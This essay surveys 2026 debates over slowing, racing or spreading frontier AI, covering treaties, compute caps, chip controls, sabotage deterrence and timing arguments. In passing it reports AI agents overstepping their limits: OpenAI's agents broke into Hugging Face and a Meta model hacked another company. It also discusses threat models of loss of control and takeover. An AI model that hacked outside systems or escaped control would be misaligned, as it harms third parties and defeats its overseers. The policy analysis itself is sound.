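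Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the planners would not go even slower. Agreements tend to break down over time. The last American–Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners also estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a cheater could use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let almost anyone train a dangerous model. If this is right, it is also a problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who expect that their halt might have to last for decades.

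Even with this slowdown, change would be fast. In the scenario described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A public dividend supports everyone else. But citizens lose a source of leverage over their government when it no longer needs them as workers or taxpayers, so ten extra years alone would not make democracy safe.

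A more technical objection is that the plan would make its own failure more dangerous. The deal holds back software from about 2030 but lets compute keep growing, by roughly 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The planners estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from these figures that if the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be 5², or 25, times faster. If it collapsed in 2040, after four, the explosion would be 5⁴, or roughly 600, times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

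The planners rely on deterrence to prevent this, through what they call mutually assured compute destruction. Any power that broke the deal would expect the others to destroy its data centres. The essay, from the research group Forethought, argues that they probably would not. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Plan A needs the United States to be willing to strike Chinese data centres if China breaks the deal, but the same fear would discourage it from doing so. This seems a serious weakness, and it would affect any deal that lets compute accumulate while relying on a political agreement to limit its use.

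Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, makes a much simpler proposal in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. He asks the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Inspectors would treat large data centres like declared nuclear sites, and could find them easily because satellites can detect both the buildings and their heat. Other countries could join and build more than their current share to serve their own people. Wenger argues that companies would also benefit, because their customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do and a slowdown would let revenue catch up with investment. He expects the stock market to fall as a result, but thinks this would be better than a larger crash later.

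Wenger's cap would leave less compute ready for use if the agreement failed. But existing data centres could keep running, and companies could keep improving their methods and replace old chips with more efficient ones to get more computation from the same electricity. Wenger believes that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on massive new capacity. OpenAI's expectation that compute will become a bottleneck gives this some support, but Wenger doesn't say how low the cap should be, so it is hard to judge how much time it would gain.

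The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in 2025, is more concerned with making sure that someone can slow AI development when it matters than with choosing its speed. In essays published in 2025, he describes "capability restraint" as the ability to hold back development when safety requires it, and says people must build this ability alongside better safety methods and better ways of measuring risk. A single developer can exercise restraint, several can agree on it, or governments can impose it. Restraint may be most valuable when AI is good enough to help with safety research but not yet able to overpower people, because it could prolong that period. A government that waited for proof of danger would have to invent the inspections and legal powers during the emergency. Creating them earlier takes relatively few resources, but they gain time only if someone uses them, and a government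 might abuse them.

### The complaint that this is still a race

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law, including Amodei's insistence that states be allowed to exceed its requirements and that companies remain liable for harm. But he disagrees with Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier adopts good practices and others copy them. Amodei says this often works through recruitment, because other companies become interested in a practice when several candidates tell them it is why they chose Anthropic.

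Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". A company that races to set an example also makes its rivals race, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively, which makes it harder to justify staying in front on grounds of influence. His stronger defence is that less careful companies or authoritarian states would take Anthropic's place if it fell back. That may be true, but any leading company could make the same argument.

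Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that nobody will know how to confidently align superintelligence within a year or two, and that a slowdown would have to last many years. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. An American slowdown that used up the whole lead would therefore be shorter than Lifland thinks necessary, and probably shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. A longer one would require China to slow down too or fall further behind, which is one reason Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips.

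### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him to set the pace. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when it called for a slowdown, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Karpf argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, and expects the company to revise any that get in its way. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

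The November essay answers part of this by calling for mandatory testing and for a government that can block a model, neither of which is self-regulation. Even the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. But Karpf's suspicion about who writes the rules still applies, because a law modelled on Anthropic's existing practices would be easier for Anthropic to follow than for its competitors. Congress could reduce this problem by setting the waiting period itself, at 90 days or more, instead of starting from what a company finds tolerable.

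Giving the decision to governments leaves open who should make it. Under Plan A, two governments would set the ceiling for the world, and other countries would have little say. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about research in *AI 2040* but says the plan lacks any real procedure for reaching decisions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) looks beyond companies and states and proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity. The assembly would have a better claim to speak for the public than any laboratory, but governments would still have to carry out its decisions.

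### Is a slowdown easier to define than a pause?

Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder if it meant stopping AI and later restarting from a worse position, but he admits that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. Supporters of a pause think this uncertainty favours their position. A government that wants a pause can forbid training beyond a fixed limit and check whether anyone has crossed it, whereas one that wants to slow development must choose a rate, defend it and find a reliable way to measure progress. Critics object that nobody would know when to end a pause, but supporters reply that nobody would know when to allow the next step in a slowdown either.

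A pause needs fewer decisions than a slowdown, but it isn't simple either. Sanders and Casar struggled to define what their bill would stop, and when OpenAI restricted its Astra model, most of the freed chips moved to other models. A slowdown also makes mistakes easier to correct, since a regulator who chose the wrong waiting period could change it without shutting down or restarting an industry. However, companies can argue over every number in a slowdown. Leicht warns that if nobody works out the details in advance, alarmed politicians will do something cruder, such as closing a laboratory or banning all new models.

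The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. Lifland and colleagues advocate a slowdown, but they would first pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. They would then try to negotiate either Plan A or the stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. They would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing the race.

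## The case for democracies staying ahead

People who want democracies to stay ahead assume that somebody will build superintelligence, even if treaties forbid it. Their worst fear, apart from extinction, is that a dictatorship will build it first. Many also worry about losing control of AI, but they think a comfortable lead would give a democracy time to be careful, which it would not have if it were level with its rival.

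### What an authoritarian victory could mean

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He claims that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

Superintelligence could do this by speeding up the invention of every other weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure in one blow, letting its owner subdue rivals without having to neutralize their nuclear missiles. If AI could neutralize the missiles as well, the winner would have what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", with every other state at its mercy.

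A lead of a few months might be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed, so ten thousand copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a country that started six months before its rival would achieve what used to take five years before the rival began. The rival would then face weapons five years ahead of its own.

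An authoritarian winner might also rule forever. Dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire, officials changed sides or foreign armies invaded. A state could use AI to watch everyone and replace soldiers and officials, and if it had a strategic monopoly, it would have no foreign army to fear. Aschenbrenner feared this kind of lasting totalitarian rule, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call the fear reasonable. A democratic winner could also abuse its power, but it would start with elections, courts and a free press that might restrain it.

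Aschenbrenner also thought a country well ahead could use some of its lead to spend extra months on alignment during an intelligence explosion. In his view, the United States could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

### Amodei's coalition and Trump's race

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries, and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a military equal.

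Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has continued to argue that democracies should stay ahead in AI. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic said that democracies must lead and that authoritarian countries must not use AI to establish global military dominance. In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His later call for a slowdown fits this strategy, because the slowdown would use up part of a lead that export controls would lengthen.

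The Trump administration has adopted the goal of winning, but with much less caution. In 2025 it announced that it would pursue "global AI dominance" and remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that winning would help address the risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the warnings to hoaxes, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Within days he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports.

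Aschenbrenner's argument requires a government that will give up some of its lead for safety. Trump accepts that AI needs some regulation, and in November he said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". But Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such a government. They note that the administration's job cuts in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety.

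Some people who want America to win the race think it could be much more cautious and still win. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that it matters who gets superintelligence first, but argues that safety rules would have too small an effect to decide the race, and might even help. This is plausible for testing and disclosure rules, but less so for a slowdown of a year or two, because the American lead is so short.

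### How chip controls would protect a lead

Ideas and software cross borders easily, but advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. With fewer chips, a country can train fewer large models and run fewer experiments. It can also run fewer AI systems that do research, so a shortage should hurt more as AI takes over its own development.

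Under the licensing scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, a seller would tell the government which chips it was exporting, who would receive them and whether anyone planned to move them later. Buyers with good track records could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in each data centre with what had been reported. This could catch, for example, a company in Singapore that bought chips legally and shipped them on to China.

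Changes to a chip's built-in software could make smuggling even harder. A chip could exchange signals with several stations at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 km away. Several such measurements would usually show which country it was in. Chips could also require a new digital licence periodically and stop working without one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these measures to stop all smuggling.

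Their main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Holding back China is more ambitious, because China can build its own chips and data centres. The results so far are mixed. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) finds China well behind in computing power. But *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI competition, reports that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison. A chip shortage may limit how many AIs China can run more than the quality of its best one.

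The US government has not applied the controls consistently either. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see such loosening as a sign that the government doesn't always act as if it were in a race. Anyone who believes chips will decide the balance of power should find the sale hard to defend.

### Deterring a rival with sabotage

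Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, agree with Aschenbrenner about the stakes but reject a race for monopoly. Their co-author Wang is a more surprising critic of such a race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By March he had joined them in a paper warning against an American project to build superintelligence first.

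The paper still recommends that the United States compete in chips, drones and the wider economy. But it predicts that rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to seize a monopoly through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would have a reason to act whether the project succeeded or failed, because a superintelligence could threaten their survival if another state controlled it and would threaten everyone's if nobody did.

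The threat applies to "destabilizing" projects, above all fully automated recursive self-improvement, and not to ordinary AI services. A rival could respond in increasingly severe ways.

| Step | What the rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and spy on their staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often |
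| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or disrupt data centres and their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its data centres underground. Building underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to tell each other what would trigger each response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless data centre by mistake.

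Critics doubt that the threat is credible, much as Forethought doubts Plan A's threat to destroy data centres. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and say a visible intelligence explosion might provoke a similar response. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that the threat would work in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

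Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a state would have to strike first, relying on its spies' account of what was happening inside a foreign data centre. It would also have to decide when automation had gone too far, which is hard because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. It could start a war over an ordinary product by acting early, or wait until it was too late.

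Hendrycks and colleagues point out that secret sabotage could escape detection because training runs often go wrong anyway. But a government that blamed its failures on software bugs would have no reason to be deterred. The targets may also become harder to find as developers learn to manage with fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, which seems more realistic than relying on the threat alone to keep the peace.

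### Why racing might defeat itself

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race, and each undermines part of Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States might lose. If it won, it would need China not to attack while it finished the work. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses.

A race could also make war more likely by pushing both sides to automate military decisions. A nuclear power that was falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a nuclear launch.

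Fear of defeat could also lead governments to accept very high risks of losing control of AI, and the least cautious competitor could set the risk for everyone. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said the chance of igniting the atmosphere had to be below three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

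Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should share its safety research even without a treaty, since nobody benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can share safety research and still stay ahead, provided the research doesn't also make the rival's AI more capable.

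Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing fails on its own assumptions. They grant that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could escape this danger if China didn't understand the stakes, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that very hard. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but in a race that close the United States would have no lead that it could use to work on safety.

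Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, American work helps it keep up, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Theft may already be the easier course, since *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American laboratories, says that all of them are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them to improve security would damage the companies and send talent abroad.

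If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, loss of control also becomes more likely. Slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. Even if the technology worked perfectly, the few Americans who controlled it would gain the same advantage over other Americans, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

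This is a strong objection to a crash programme, but a weaker one to staying ahead in general. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can keep a broad technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Some experts also reject an assumption that the two grant, that a decisive advantage is possible. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find this idea very hard to accept. If the specialists are right, the urgent case for racing is much weaker, and so is the claim that racing would provoke an attack.

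Opponents of racing also have to be careful about how they combine their objections. Deterrence by sabotage fails if China would never dare to attack American data centres, but racing is then less likely to cause a war. China's willingness to attack would make deterrence more credible but racing more dangerous. Nobody knows whether China would attack, and a government that guessed wrong could start a nuclear war.

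Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other. But they also describe a case where the United States would build superintelligence anyway, because it expects a 10% chance of losing control if it does and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. A government concerned only with its own survival would take the smaller risk and build. The choice therefore depends heavily on what China intends.

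### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese companies are interested in building AGI. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was committed to building it, and Moonshot says it has the same goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post argues that these companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

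Experts disagree about how seriously China takes AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people think. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Sheehan says China's leaders care about AI more than any other technology, but value it mainly for what it can do for other industries. Their biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science and the rest of the economy.

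Rendall and colleagues find no sign of the secrecy and strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu let anyone download their leading models, which a country seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to allow. This doesn't rule out a secret project, but much of the lobbying that promotes the claim that China is racing comes from the American technology industry.

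Beijing's own statements are harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September 2026, while American researchers were warning of extinction, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering" and was more immediately afraid that people would use AI to tear society apart. Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

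Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of governing AI globally, Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract on its website.

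Sheehan calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others read it as the journal's view, not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. A similar concern had already appeared on *Qiushi*'s website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Zhong (2026) wrote there that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. Zhong blamed America's reliance on the market and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer.

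Qing doesn't call for a slowdown either. Qing wants AI to remain under human control, but with room for industry to experiment. Qing says that repeated export controls by "individual countries" have damaged trust and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. People hoping for a treaty can cite the essay's admission of danger, but the rest of it supports those who expect China to keep going.

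On the public evidence, China has companies pursuing AGI and a government that wants AI used throughout the economy, but no visible state project to reach superintelligence first. That weakens the case for a crash programme, but democracies still have reason to keep a lead, because China could catch up without meaning to race, and its government could adopt its companies' aims. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. If so, an American slowdown would probably slow them too, though perhaps not by as much.

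## The case for letting AI spread and adapting to it

Opponents of a slowdown have different reasons for their position. Some think nobody can stop a useful technology from arriving, and that delaying it would cause deaths. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. A third group expects superintelligence soon and thinks people will be safest if everyone can use it. These arguments partly contradict each other, so refuting one doesn't refute the others.

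### Would someone build it anyway?

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that trains AI agents to write software, set out to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the company's three founders compare humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley despite any barriers people put in its way.

Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

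These cases suggest that one inventor who abstains makes little difference, but they don't show what would happen if everyone abstained, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminium smelting. The founders therefore consider technologies that governments did try to restrict. They argue that nuclear power was easy to hold back because coal and gas could replace it, while nuclear weapons had no substitute, so several countries built them. They treat human cloning as a weak counterexample because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

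In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that no evidence could refute this theory, because whenever people give up a technology, the theory's defenders can say that it didn't offer a big enough advantage. Drago also points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, so societies don't always adopt what looks useful. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity might become better at acting together, which a theory based on its past behaviour would miss.

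The founders also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. That concession matters more than the argument about the Aztecs, because Amodei's law or Plan A would require only a delay. If the founders are right, a permanent ban will fail, but a slowdown could still give researchers time to learn how to control superintelligence before someone builds it.

The careers of Mechanize's founders suggest that individual choices affect the pace of AI development. In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize, which had about 35 employees, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). By September Google had completed a deal to take on the company's talent, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026). If a few dozen people are worth anything near that much, what they choose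 to work on probably matters.

### What a delay would cost

Barnett and colleagues also think a delay would be wrong, because automated research could find cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people. About 60 million people die every year, so if superintelligence could have saved most of them, a year's delay would be one of the deadliest decisions anyone has made.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of an AI catastrophe, has tried to calculate the trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since without it everyone alive today will die of something anyway, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

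In his simplest case, people have about 40 years left to live on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy whenever

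(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable. This case compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it doesn't show whether waiting would be better. His fuller models allow safety to improve over time and give less weight to the thousandth year of a life than to the fiftieth. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

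The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only doubled the 40 years people have left, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 50%. The result depends even more on what a delay achieves. If waiting a year lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an average of 82 million lives in a world of 8.2 billion people. That is more than the 60 million lost during the wait, even if superintelligence would have saved them all. On Bostrom's own terms, then, a delay saves lives if Amodei is right that a year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk, but loses lives if safety research would make almost no progress in that time.

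Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent future generations from living, and counting them would make caution much more valuable. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that the paper leaves out other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads it as mostly favouring a rush, and calls that position "abhorrent". The surgery comparison is also weak because a surgeon asks for the patient's consent, while nobody has asked the billions of people whom superintelligence would put at risk, some of whom would refuse.

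### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that anything so sudden is coming. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades.

In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates three stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Then people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. This last stage is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses likewise has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

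If change is gradual, societies can respond as it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over limits on who may have powerful AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences such as spam filters than into the model itself. They worry that restricting access would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems that might fail. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that their case against restrictions doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

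The events of 2026 have weakened their view of what AI can do more than their view of how it spreads. The essay called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People can still argue about the definition of superintelligence, but it is now hard to believe that human ability is a natural limit for machines.

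However, AI's success in mathematics doesn't by itself change how a hospital works. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts that AI's poor ability to learn still limits its productivity at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. So slow adoption remains a good reason to doubt that most jobs will vanish next year.

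Slow adoption is a much weaker reason to doubt recursive self-improvement. An AI company can use its models in its own laboratory without waiting for customers, regulators or hospital committees, as OpenAI already does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to the public either. Slow adoption protects people from the dangers of widely used AI, but not from a system that becomes dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

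### Superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years and worries mainly about who will have it. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He also argues that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to secure their own systems.

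Zuckerberg concludes that the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself. He promises free versions for billions of people, with a private mode that even Meta couldn't see into. He would give the government early copies of unfinished models so that it can fix weaknesses in critical systems, rather than make the public wait.

The comparison works for lawyers because each side can answer the other, but someone with a superintelligent biologist would need to release a virus only once to start a pandemic, and the victims couldn't undo it by owning the same software. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, finds no answer in Zuckerberg's essay to harms of this kind. Zuckerberg does propose controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also says companies should change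 course if harmful examples emerge, but the first example of an engineered virus might kill millions.

Platformer also complains that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who has AI, when companies are still struggling to control it. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he published the essay days after a Meta model hacked another company. His recommendations, which include faster construction of data centres and looser rules on training data, would also help Meta commercially. But many people with no stake in Meta also fear concentrated power, and the argument deserves an answer regardless of who makes it.

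Zuckerberg himself raises the biggest problem with this approach, which is that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. An owner with such an AI and 2% of the world's compute would have the equivalent of 200 units against 98 for everyone else combined. About 1% would be enough to overtake everyone else. Billions of people could have excellent personal assistants and still be powerless against that owner.

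Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another. He also wants them to reserve most of their compute for people's own goals. He cannot ensure either, and he says that any laboratory that refuses to devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. There may be little time to arrange something better. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year without a slowdown (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The AI's developer would have it before the public did.

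Access also depends on how a model is released. If people use a model on Meta's computers, Meta can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. A model that anyone can download protects access better because nobody can take back the copies, but this also means that nobody can recall a dangerous one. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta now gives priority to models it can keep to itself, although Zuckerberg says it will soon resume releasing some openly.

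Wide access to AI could make courts fairer and software safer, and spare people from depending on one supplier. But it can't protect them from an owner whose private AI is far stronger than theirs. For that, they would need some power over the owner, through means such as competition law or rules about who gets to use the best systems.

### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also fears concentrated power, but he would be more selective about what to speed up. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in which funders and engineers would concentrate on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help the public judge whether a claim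 is true. Most of these work without a central authority that watches everyone.

Drago makes a similar case for choosing which technologies come first, and cites renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," Drago writes. Offence and defence are harder to separate in AI, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Defences also take time to install. Cleaning the air in every school would take years, while a company can release a model in a day.

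Defenders therefore need a head start, and a slowdown is one way to provide it. Buterin seems to have accepted this. In January 2025 he suggested that, if milder measures weren't enough, the world should be able to cut available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. His proposal to build defenses is better understood as something to do before or during a slowdown than as an alternative to one.

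### What Erdil and Kokotajlo still dispute

In November 2026, Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a Mechanize co-founder who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot.

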